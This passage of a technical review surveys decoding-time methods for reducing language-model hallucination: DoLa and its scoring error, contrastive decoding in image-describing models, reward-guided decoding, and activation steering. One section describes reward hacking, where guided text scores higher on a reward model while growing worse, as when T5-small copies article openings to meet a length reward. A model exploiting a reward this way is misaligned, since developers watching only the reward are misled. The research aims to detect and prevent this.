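The error concerned MC2, the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers on a list. To find the probability of an answer, researchers add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it the same. The original study added up DoLa's raw scores without applying the softmax. These scores were positive, so each extra token raised the total. This favored longer answers, and in TruthfulQA the right answer is sometimes the longest.

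Da Silva and colleagues showed how strong this effect was with a control that used no early layers. They shifted the ordinary logits so that none was negative, then added 20 to each. A softmax would cancel this change, but without one, a four-token answer gains at least 80 points and an eight-token answer at least 160. The change raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 from 0.41 to 0.62, the same as DoLa's score in their own rerun without the softmax. It also raised Llama 3 8B's MC2 from 0.49 to 0.65, although DoLa, when scored correctly, did not improve that model's result.

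With correct scoring, DoLa's MC2 on LLaMA-7B was 0.52 instead of the published 0.64. This is still a substantial gain over ordinary decoding's 0.41, but it required removing the plausibility threshold. At the original threshold of 0.1, MC2 was only 0.44. MC1, the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first, was 25.5% at that threshold, compared with 25.7% for ordinary decoding.

The next table gives the results for all ten models at their best settings. FACTOR tests whether a model gives the factual continuation of a news article a higher probability than the false ones.

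| Model | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
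| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

Only the original LLaMA and Pythia, another early model, improved noticeably on TruthfulQA, and Pythia got worse on FACTOR. An appendix gives somewhat different TruthfulQA scores for Qwen 2 7B and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but DoLa gained less than 2 points there too. The researchers chose the settings that scored best on the test questions themselves, which should have favoured DoLa.

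They then looked for the pattern that DoLa relies on. In most of the models, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Both answers gain about equally between the weak prediction and the strong one, so subtracting an early layer's prediction does little to separate them. The researchers couldn't establish why the original LLaMA differed. They suspected a later training stage that is common in newer models, but OLMo already showed the sharp rise early in its first stage.

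The scoring error does not affect the answers that LLaMA generated itself. A softmax never changes which token ranks first, so greedy decoding produces the same text with or without it. The rise from 26.9% to 40.8% is therefore still valid for LLaMA-7B, but the results on other models give little reason to expect a similar rise in them.

### Controls from models that read images

Some of the most tightly controlled tests of contrastive methods use models that describe images. People have already labelled the objects in the test images, so a program can check automatically whether a description mentions something that isn't there. The weaker prediction comes from the same model with a damaged input:

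- **Visual contrastive decoding** corrupts the picture with random noise.
- **Instruction contrastive decoding** leaves the picture intact but puts a misleading instruction before the user's request.
- **Self-introspective decoding** discards all but the least informative parts of the picture after the first few layers.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026), Bendre, Gupta and colleagues asked whether contrastive methods worked for the reasons their inventors gave. The usual tests compare contrastive sampling with ordinary sampling, both at a temperature of 1. Bendre and colleagues added greedy decoding, along with sampling that kept the plausibility threshold but dropped the subtraction. Three models each described 500 photographs, and the table shows the share of descriptions that mentioned at least one object not in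 the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Threshold only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | **50.0%** | **22.8%** | **29.4%** |

Greedy decoding was best on all three models. On two of them, the threshold alone beat both contrastive methods, so the subtraction made the results worse. Much of the apparent benefit of contrast came from the threshold, which removes improbable tokens and so moves sampling closer to greedy decoding.

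Another control replaced the subtracted difference with random noise of about the same size. For LLaVA-1.5, the error rate was 51.4% with noise and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. For self-introspective decoding, the rates were almost equal, at 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the method itself.

Bendre and colleagues also used 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Adding the same constant to the score for "Yes" on every question gave LLaVA-1.5 an accuracy of 86.9%, above greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods. The researchers chose the best constant after trying several, which somewhat inflates the accuracy, but a constant can't contain information about a particular picture. A contrastive method can therefore raise its score on such questions just by changing how readily the model answers "Yes". Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5%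 of the model's false "Yes" answers further toward "Yes".

The model's activations suggest why the subtraction failed. Even when the model received the damaged input, a simple classifier could predict from them whether the object was present. Since both predictions contained this information, most of it cancelled out in the subtraction.

Every contrastive method in these tests is described as sampling its tokens, so the results don't show whether combining contrast with greedy decoding could improve on greedy decoding alone.

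### The best results for contrast

Chen, Li and colleagues published a more favourable test in *CONCOR* in November 2026. They agreed that the usual benchmarks are misleading and confirmed that the threshold alone reduces invented objects. They also found that contrastive methods make descriptions wordier. When they started a description with extra adjectives but no extra objects, the share of continuations with an invented object rose from 20% to 32%. A contrastive method can therefore affect hallucination indirectly by changing the style of a description.

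To test the subtraction alone, they wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,000 photographs. Most questions listed one object that was in the photograph and four that were not. They compared the scores at the first token of the answer and applied no threshold. They also included AvisC, which creates its weaker prediction by altering the model's representation of the image based on where the model's attention goes. The table shows LLaVA-1.5 7B's results on questions with one right answer.

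| Method | Subtraction favours the real object | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive | 41.6% of questions | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Self-introspective | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

For at least some of the methods, these results are much better than those Bendre and colleagues found. At α = 1, AvisC corrected 255 wrong answers and made 15 right ones wrong. It also raised accuracy in all eight combinations of model and question type, including from 47.2% to 71.3% for InstructBLIP 7B. Instruction contrastive decoding was less reliable and reduced that model's accuracy to 41.7%.

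The last column follows from the formula. A larger α enlarges the adjustment without changing its direction, so methods that nearly always favoured the real object improved, while the other two got worse.

Both studies find little or no useful signal in visual contrastive decoding, but they differ on self-introspective decoding. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the subtraction contains no signal specific to hallucination, because it raised the scores of invented objects more often than it lowered them. However, the choice of word depends on whether the scores of real objects rise more. In their LLaVA-1.5 measurements, self-introspective decoding raised the scores of real objects by 0.85 on average and those of invented objects by 0.27. This suggests a weak signal in the right direction, though it was not enough to beat greedy decoding in the descriptions.

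*CONCOR* reports accuracy for sampled answers, and its main results include no greedy baseline. Subtracting a flatter prediction can widen the gap between the top answer and the others, much as lowering the temperature does. Sampled answers then become more accurate even if the ranking stays the same, which may explain some of AvisC's gain. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, AvisC raised accuracy only from 83.1% to 84.5%, but it answered "Yes" more often when the object was present and less often when it was absent, and a general bias toward "Yes" could not produce both changes.

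Other researchers apply the subtraction only where it seems necessary. *HTDC* (Liu, 2026) intervenes only when a model's predictions fluctuate from layer to layer. It then compares the normal prediction with two weaker ones, one made with a degraded image and one made without the content of the question.

| | Descriptions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that were invented | Real objects mentioned |
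|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary | 18.2% | 6.2% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HTDC | 11.6% | 4.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary | 21.6% | 7.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, HTDC | 4.4% | 1.7% | 39.4% |

Qwen3-VL made far fewer errors but also left out about a sixth of the real objects it had mentioned before. Shorter descriptions alone would not explain the drop in errors, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell. In the same test, DoLa reduced the share of Qwen3-VL's descriptions with an invented object to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of real objects mentioned to 29.0%. DAMO, which smooths changes between layers and subtracts nothing, did about as well as HTDC, with invented objects in 3.4% of descriptions and 39.6% of real objects mentioned. These results support intervening in the model's predictions but don't show that subtraction is the best way to do it.

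### What the image tests imply for text

The image tests raise the question of whether contrastive methods for text also gained mainly from less random sampling. The answer depends on the baseline each study used.

| Result on text | Baseline | Could less random sampling explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding: more coherent continuations | Nucleus sampling | In part |
| Context-aware decoding: more faithful summaries | Nucleus sampling | Possibly |
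| Context-aware decoding: answers that match altered documents | Greedy decoding | No |
| DoLa: more true and informative answers from LLaMA | Greedy decoding | No |

There is some evidence that contrastive decoding does more than avoid random draws. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores, GPT-2 XL's continuations of Wikipedia articles had an average similarity to the prompt of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for greedy decoding and 0.57 for nucleus sampling. However, this embedding-based score is a rough guide to topic, and the main results don't include a test of the threshold without the subtraction. In the image tests, the threshold alone accounted for much of the apparent gain.

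The way information cancels out in the image models also helps explain the mixed results on text. Adding noise to a picture leaves much of its content in the weaker prediction, so the subtraction removes useful information along with the errors. Context-aware decoding makes its weaker prediction without any of the document, so the difference between its two predictions reflects the document's content. That fits the method's large gains on altered documents and its failures when the document is misleading or adds nothing. DoLa has a different problem in the newer models that Da Silva and colleagues examined. The early layers of those models favour neither the right answer nor the wrong one, so there is no error for the subtraction to remove.

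## Guiding word choice with a reward model or an aligned model

Contrastive methods steer a model away from a deliberately worse prediction. Developers can also guide its word choice with a second model trained on human preferences, either a reward model, which scores text, or an aligned model, which has already learned from such scores. They usually do this to make replies more helpful or less harmful without retraining the original model, and few studies check whether the replies also become more accurate.

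### The reward-weighted target

A model that simply maximised reward would produce whatever text scored highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the reference model. If r(y) is the reward for a complete response y, and π(y) is the probability that the guided model gives it, the goal is to maximise

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

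Here π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and the KL divergence measures how far π lies from it. A larger β pulls the model back more strongly. The best possible distribution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the goal, which becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

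The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 90% of its answers and Canberra in 10%, and the reward model scores "Canberra" one point higher. The formula then multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by exp(1/β).

| β | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10% | 90% |
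| 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 14% |

If the reward model scored "Sydney" one point higher than the alternatives, a β of 0.5 would raise that answer's probability from 90% to over 98%. The value of β determines how closely the model follows the reward, whether or not the reward favours the truth. The result also depends on how likely the reference model was to give the right answer. At β = 1, a right answer that it gives once in a million tries would need a reward almost 14 points higher than the wrong answers to become as likely as all of them together.

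### What is lost one token at a time

No decoder can compute the normalizing constant Z, because that would require summing over every possible response. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the exact target distribution with an approximation that works one token at a time.

There is an exact version for single tokens, which multiplies each token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the response after that token. But this average depends on text the model has not yet written, so practical methods estimate it with less computation.

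A poor estimate of a partial answer's eventual reward can lead the model into an error it can't undo. For example, suppose that when asked for an obscure person's birthday, the reference model starts with "On" 80% of the time and then always gives a wrong date. Otherwise, it starts with "I" and continues "don't know". If the reward is −1 for a wrong date and 1 for abstaining, the exact target at β = 1 abstains 65% of the time. But a reward model that sees only "On" or "I" has little evidence for its score, and if it scores them equally, the guided model still abstains only 20% of the time. Guidance on later tokens can't correct this, because every date available after "On" is wrong.

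### Blending an aligned model with its reference

Developers who have already trained an aligned model can guide decoding without consulting the reward model again. The ratio between the aligned model's probabilities and the reference model's reveals the reward, up to a constant:

r(y) / β = ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + ln Z

Changing the penalty from β to β/λ is therefore equivalent to raising this ratio to the power λ. Decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, does so at each token, which amounts to a weighted sum of the two models' logits:

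probabilities = softmax[λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits]

The text comes from the reference model at λ = 0, from the aligned model at λ = 1, and from a mix of the two in between. Values above 1 move the text further from the reference model than the aligned model does, as if developers had trained the aligned model with a weaker penalty. The weighted sum then equals the aligned logits plus (λ − 1) times the difference between aligned and reference logits, which is the contrastive formula with the reference model supplying the weaker prediction.

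The token-level version is only approximate unless λ is 0 or 1. Suppose both models start a response with A or B equally often. After A, the reference model gives two continuations equal probability, while the aligned model gives one 90% and the other 10%. After B, there is only one continuation. At λ = 2, the exact formula starts with A 62% of the time, because A can lead to a response with a high reward. DeRa still starts with A 50% of the time, because both models give A and B equal probability as the first token.

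The choice of λ can affect hallucination. For example, a model summarising a document might have three candidates for its next token, one supported by the document, one invented and one meaningless noise. Their reference logits are 1, 2 and −3, and their aligned logits are 2, 1 and −1.

| λ | Supported | Invented | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
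| 2 | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 0.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 26.9% | under 0.1% | 73.1% |

Alignment raised the supported token's logit by 1 and the noise token's by 2. The increase for noise hardly matters at λ = 1, since noise is still very unlikely, but a larger λ amplifies it along with the improvement. At λ = 5, the model almost never invents anything but mostly writes nonsense. DeRa lacks the plausibility threshold from contrastive decoding, which would prevent this because the aligned model gives noise less than a tenth of the probability of its top token.

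Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested PaLM 2, an older Google model. The task was to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding anything. They trained one copy of PaLM 2 as a reward model, used it to train a second copy not to hallucinate, and then varied λ from 0.011 to 10.

In their published example about forgiving student loans, the text at λ = 0.011 added a claim that was not among the supplied arguments, that such debt weighs most on people with low incomes. At λ = 2, the text kept to the supplied arguments. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray numbers and characters. The added claim may well be true, so the test concerns unfaithful statements, not factual errors. The researchers describe the trend and show examples, but they don't report how often each setting hallucinated.

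Their numerical results come from having T5-Large, an early model, summarize Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Blended models performed much like models retrained at the corresponding penalty, even at λ above 1, and some settings beat the original aligned model. DeRa doubles decoding time and memory because it runs two models, so the researchers also suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once at that value.

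### Borrowing the effects of training from smaller models

DeRa needs an aligned version of the model it controls. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning can do without one by taking the effect of training from a smaller pair:

logits = large base model + (small tuned model − small base model)

The large model contributes what it learned in pre-training, and the difference between the small models contributes the change in behaviour from fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues developed this method, called emulated fine-tuning, and used it to separate the benefits of model size in pre-training and fine-tuning. As judged by GPT-4, a larger pre-trained model mainly made answers more factual, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly made them more helpful. This would be expected if models learn most of their facts in pre-training.

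Proxy tuning uses the same arithmetic as a substitute for training the large model. Applied to Llama 2 70B with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, it closed 88% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. On TruthfulQA, proxy-tuned models were more truthful than directly tuned ones, possibly because the method leaves the large model's weights, and the knowledge in them, unchanged. This result suggests that assistant-like behaviour can come from a small model without much loss of the large model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the method supplies facts the large model lacks.

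### Choosing the best of several responses

A reward model can guide a language model that has no aligned counterpart. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward model then scores finished text, as it was trained to do. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that best-of-N approaches the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the reward-weighted target.

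If 30% of a model's independent drafts are correct, eight drafts include at least one correct one 94% of the time. Whether the system picks a correct draft depends on the reward model, and reward models often rank different responses first. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three reward models. UltraRM's top choice matched that of one other model on 36% of the prompts and that of the third on 20%. Random choices would match 10% of the time. The prompts ask for helpful and harmless replies and mostly have no single right answer, so the disagreement doesn't measure factual mistakes.

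### Scoring every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply the reward model at every step instead. Their method takes the k most probable tokens, attaches each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. Each token's total is

score = language model's score + w × reward

where w is the weight on the reward. The greedy version picks the highest total, and another version samples from the totals. If "Sydney" has a logit of 2 and "Canberra" has 1, then at w = 1.5 "Canberra" wins if its reward is more than 0.67 points higher. With ten candidates per step, a reply of 128 tokens takes 1,280 reward scores, whereas choosing among ten finished replies takes ten.

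In their main test of ARGS, Khanov and colleagues used a LLaMA-7B model that they had fine-tuned on responses people preferred. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated its responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The GPT-4 result is more independent, because the same reward model both guided the text and scored it. That reward model agreed with people on about three quarters of the validation pairs.

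Coherence, which the researchers measured as similarity between prompt and response, stayed about the same at weights of 0.5 and 1 but fell when the weight was too large. Beyond a certain weight, even the average reward fell. The researchers suggest that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately and damages the response as a whole.

In October 2025, Kanai and colleagues tested ARGS on newer models and found much greater damage. They used two reward models, UltraRM and Eurus, and two sets of prompts, and compared ARGS with the best of 1,024 responses. The coherence columns show the range across all four combinations of reward model and prompt set. The reward columns cover only UltraRM with questions from Reddit, and scores closer to zero are better.

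| Model | Coherence, best-of-N | Coherence, ARGS | Reward, best-of-N | Reward, ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.62–0.65 | 0.43–0.61 | −2.4 | −3.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.62–0.66 | 0.07–0.23 | −1.8 | −12.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.64–0.66 | 0.03–0.26 | −3.4 | −7.1 |

Coherence, measured as the similarity between prompt and response, fell to near zero on Vicuna-7B and Gemma3-4B. The responses therefore had almost nothing in common with the prompts, but they could have been either fluent text on another subject or gibberish. Gemma3-4B's diversity scores suggest gibberish. They were higher with ARGS than with best-of-N in every test, and diversity also rose when Li and colleagues removed the plausibility threshold from contrastive decoding and the text became incoherent.

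Kanai and colleagues blame the fact that the reward models were trained to rate complete responses, while ARGS used them to rate fragments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model in the original ARGS test was also trained on complete responses. The choice of weight may also matter. Kanai and colleagues chose it by reward alone, on ten training prompts, without accounting for coherence.

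ARGS also changed the model's output distribution a lot for little benefit. On 100 prompts, its KL divergence from the original model was 78.8 and its average reward was −5.1. One setting of AISP, Kanai and colleagues' method, reached an average reward of −3.4 with a divergence of 3.0. AISP adds random changes to the activations just before the logits, scores the resulting complete responses, and shifts the next round's changes toward those that produced high scores. With 32 rounds of 32 responses, it usually achieved a higher reward than best-of-N at about the same coherence.

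AISP scored only slightly higher than best-of-N on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. By one measure of word overlap, Llama3-8B's answers were closer to a true reference answer than to a false one 42.6% of the time with AISP and 42.4% with best-of-N. By another measure, the figures were 47.9% and 45.8%. With 817 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. The test also had no unguided baseline, so it can't show whether either method made the answers more truthful than ordinary decoding.

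### Over-steering and reward hacking

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways strong guidance fails. In over-steering, the text degenerates and its reward falls too, as with ARGS on Vicuna-7B. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the text gets worse, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the text was improving.

The DeRa paper set up a simple case of reward hacking by rewarding T5-small for summaries of a certain length. A model can earn that reward by copying the start of the article and stopping at the right point. As the length reward rose, the overall quality of the summaries declined.

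Wang and colleagues found reward hacking with ARGS on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. They generated replies to 1,000 prompts at four guidance strengths and had GPT-4 compare 300 of them with unguided replies. They saw no hacking at a strength of 0.5. At higher strengths the average reward went up, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided reply in more than 60% of cases.

Their first remedy was to cap the reward for each token. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, guidance can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most

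exp(B / β)

At a strength (1/β) of 2, the reward can multiply a token's weight by up to about 22,000 with a cap of 5, but only by about 55 with a cap of 2. In the experiment, the cap of 2 prevented reward hacking even at higher strengths. This cap lowered the reward but gave better results with GPT-4. It applied only to high rewards, so a very low score could still rule out a token.

A cap has a cost, because it treats an excellent response and an acceptable one alike if both exceed it. Wang and colleagues therefore reshape the reward below the cap. They set a threshold m for each prompt and replace the original reward r with

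B / (1 + exp(−α × (r − m)))

Rewards well above the threshold move close to B, and those well below it move close to 0. A larger α makes the transition sharper. When the transition is sharpest, the best threshold equals the average original reward of the guided model's outputs. To estimate this threshold, the method scores a sample of possible responses or tokens and searches for the value that meets this condition.

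In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 points. With β = 1, using these values as rewards raises the probability of the neutral answer to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The user's average is then 1.69 points, which is also the threshold.

On Qwen3-8B with the Reddit questions, the average reward was 2.95 without guidance, 3.26 with ARGS, 3.29 with capped ARGS and 3.40 with the reshaped reward. Coherence stayed between 0.64 and 0.67. Across all tests, GPT-4 rated responses guided by the reshaped reward as good as or better than those guided by the original reward 67% of the time on average. ARGS did not collapse in these comparisons, but the researchers had set its strength low enough to avoid over-steering and reward hacking. Setting the strength this way requires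 a judge other than the reward model, because reward hacking cannot be detected from the reward alone.

### Intervening at only some tokens

Another way to limit the damage is to guide the model only where it is uncertain, leaving most tokens unchanged. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step, using the formula for semantic entropy with single tokens in place of meanings, and applies guidance only if the entropy exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.10, so the method applies guidance only when several continuations are plausible.

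Hu and colleagues trained a value model to predict the final reward from unfinished text, instead of applying an ordinary reward model to fragments. Earlier value models were trained to predict the same final score after every token, and their predictions barely changed after the first few words. The new model's predictions have to match the final score only on average over the response, so they can fall at a bad passage and recover afterwards. When the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through a response, the new model's scores dropped far more sharply than the old one's. The new model also reacted more strongly to empty filler, repeated sentences and expressions of self-doubt. The researchers did not test fluent false claims or changes of subject.

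The new value model performed much better than ARGS even when it guided every token. On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS lowered the average reward for general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, while the value model raised it to 5.53. Guiding fewer tokens usually worked even better, with the best results at 20–80% of tokens. Guiding about 20% matched picking the best of eight complete responses, with roughly a quarter of the computation.

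Part of the evaluation used TruthfulQA to test "honesty", but the main results are a reward model's ratings of the answers, which don't directly measure whether the answers were true. That reward model is from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share preferences. A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge gave similar relative results. With light guidance, Qwen3 base models matched their instruction-tuned versions on most tests. Llama 3 base models did so on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or "honesty", apparently because they were less fluent to begin with.

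Uncertainty is a poor trigger for correcting confident errors. In the Canberra example, the entropy is 0.83 whichever city ranks first, so the method would not intervene with a threshold of 1.0. It would probably also miss some follow-up errors, because Chakrabarti found that uncertainty drops soon after the first unsupported claim.

Quamar and colleagues build a reply in blocks, picking the best candidate for each, and generate more candidates for the earlier blocks. With 12 candidates for four blocks, they might generate 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block. This beat ordinary best-of-N with the same number of samples in 31 of 32 combinations of model and task, the exception being Pythia-6.9B on maths. The tasks were avoiding harm, writing positive film reviews and solving maths problems.

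The first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses a harmful request or which tone it adopts. Factual errors in long answers tend to come later, after the model has given the facts it produces most reliably. Hu and colleagues also tested guidance on early tokens alone and found it competitive for harmlessness, but its benefits soon levelled off, and on general instructions more of it made the replies worse. A guidance schedule that works for refusals may therefore work poorly for long factual answers such as biographies.

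### Evidence on hallucination and topic drift

Few of these experiments measured either failure directly.

| Method or study | Evidence on hallucination | Evidence on topic drift |
|---|---|---|
| DeRa | Examples of unfaithful statements, no rates | None |
| Emulated fine-tuning | Factuality, judged by GPT-4 | None |
| Proxy tuning | TruthfulQA | None |
| ARGS | None | Similarity to the prompt |
| AISP | TruthfulQA, scored by word overlap | Similarity to the prompt |
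| Capped and reshaped rewards | None | Similarity to the prompt |
| Guidance at uncertain tokens | TruthfulQA, scored by a reward model | None |
| More samples for early blocks | None | Similarity between neighbouring sentences |

In the tests by Khanov and colleagues, Kanai and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's instructions mentioned accuracy and relevance along with qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 combined them all into one score. A response could therefore win because it was safer or more detailed, even if it contained more false statements.

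Only DeRa's PaLM 2 test used a reward designed to reduce hallucination. Hallucination was relatively easy to score in that test because the supplied arguments contained everything the text was allowed to include. A reward for factual accuracy would have to score claims about the world, often before the model had finished generating them.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, train models to score each step of a mathematical solution. To obtain the training scores, they complete the solution several times from each step and check the final answers. They found that guided decoding helped most where a program could check the result, while subjective goals gained more from further training. Completing a biography several times, however, would not show whether a birth date in it was correct. The reward model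 would need to have learned the date already or look it up, so it would supply the fact as well as guide the choice of words.

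## Steering the model's internal activations

A reward model adjusts token scores after the language model computes them, while activation steering changes the internal activations from which those scores are computed. If activations differ consistently between true and false answers, adding that difference to them might make the model more truthful without an outside source of facts.

### How a steering vector works

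A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same question with a truthful and an untruthful answer, and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

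vector = average on truthful answers − average on untruthful answers

While the model writes, the method multiplies this vector by a strength λ and adds it to the residual stream at the same layer:

new activation = old activation + λ × vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two truthful answers produce activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two untruthful ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the vector is their difference, (3, 0). At λ = 1, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (5, 5), and at λ = 2 it becomes (8, 5). The vector's second number is 0 because both groups have the same average there.

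The vector also captures any other differences between the groups. If the truthful answers were also more formal, the vector would make the model more formal too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much this mixing weakens steering by adding an irrelevant topic to the training examples. Ordinary steering lost 46% of its effect, while a version that removes unrelated variation lost 12%.

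The choice of layer matters because the method adds the same vector for every question. Adding it just before the final scores would shift each token's logit by roughly the same amount for every question, so it could not favour "Canberra" in one answer and "Wellington" in another. Adding it earlier lets the remaining layers combine it with the question. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that steering had more effect at later layers, but that changing the last residual stream reliably broke the output's syntax.

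Steering strength involves a similar trade-off. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense and maths questions first rose as strength increased, then began to fall. Developers still find the right value mostly by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

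### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this idea to truthfulness. They used LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They steered individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism, in four steps:

1. They joined each TruthfulQA question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded every head's activations at the last token.
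2. For each head, they trained a probe to predict from these activations whether the answer was true. The best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs, but for many heads the probe did no better than chance.
3. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and computed the difference between each head's average activations on true and false answers.
4. During generation, they moved the output of each selected head in that direction at every token.

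For a selected head, the change is

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues chose α = 15, which moves the head's output by 15 standard deviations along θ.

The table shows each model's results without and with the intervention. Each share of informative answers is the published combined score divided by the truth score.

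| | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 31.6% → 49.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 55.6% → 88.6% |
| Informative answers | 97% → 89% | 99% → 98% | 93% → 84% |
| Combined score | 30.5% → 43.5% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 51.5% → 74.0% |
| Multiple choice (MC1) | 25.7% → 25.9% | 27.8% → 31.9% | 33.3% → 38.9% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.41 |

The best-known result is the rise in Alpaca's "truthfulness" from 32.5% to 65.1%. These scores combine truth and informativeness, but truth alone rose by almost the same amount, so the gain did not come from evasive answers. Steering more than doubled the number of uninformative answers Vicuna gave. Even if all of those answers counted as true, its share of answers that were both true and informative would still have risen from about 48% to 72%. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength further, LLaMA-7B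 answered "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score eventually fell.

The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The change is equivalent to perplexity rising by 43% for Alpaca and slightly more than doubling for Vicuna.

The multiple-choice results are much weaker. With the intervention, LLaMA-7B wrote far more true answers, but it ranked the right option first almost exactly as often as before. The intervention may have changed how the model phrased its answers more than which claims it favoured. Putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's combined score to 49.5%, more than the intervention did alone. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

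Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA directions to other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia test TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, but guessing would score 50% because the model only had to choose between one true answer and one false one.

A fixed vector contains no facts about any particular question, so steering should help mainly when the model has already learned the answer. *HACK* (2025) tested this by separating hallucinations about facts the model had learned from those about facts it had not, and found steering much more effective on the first group. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for remedies in general.

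### The hallucination persona vector

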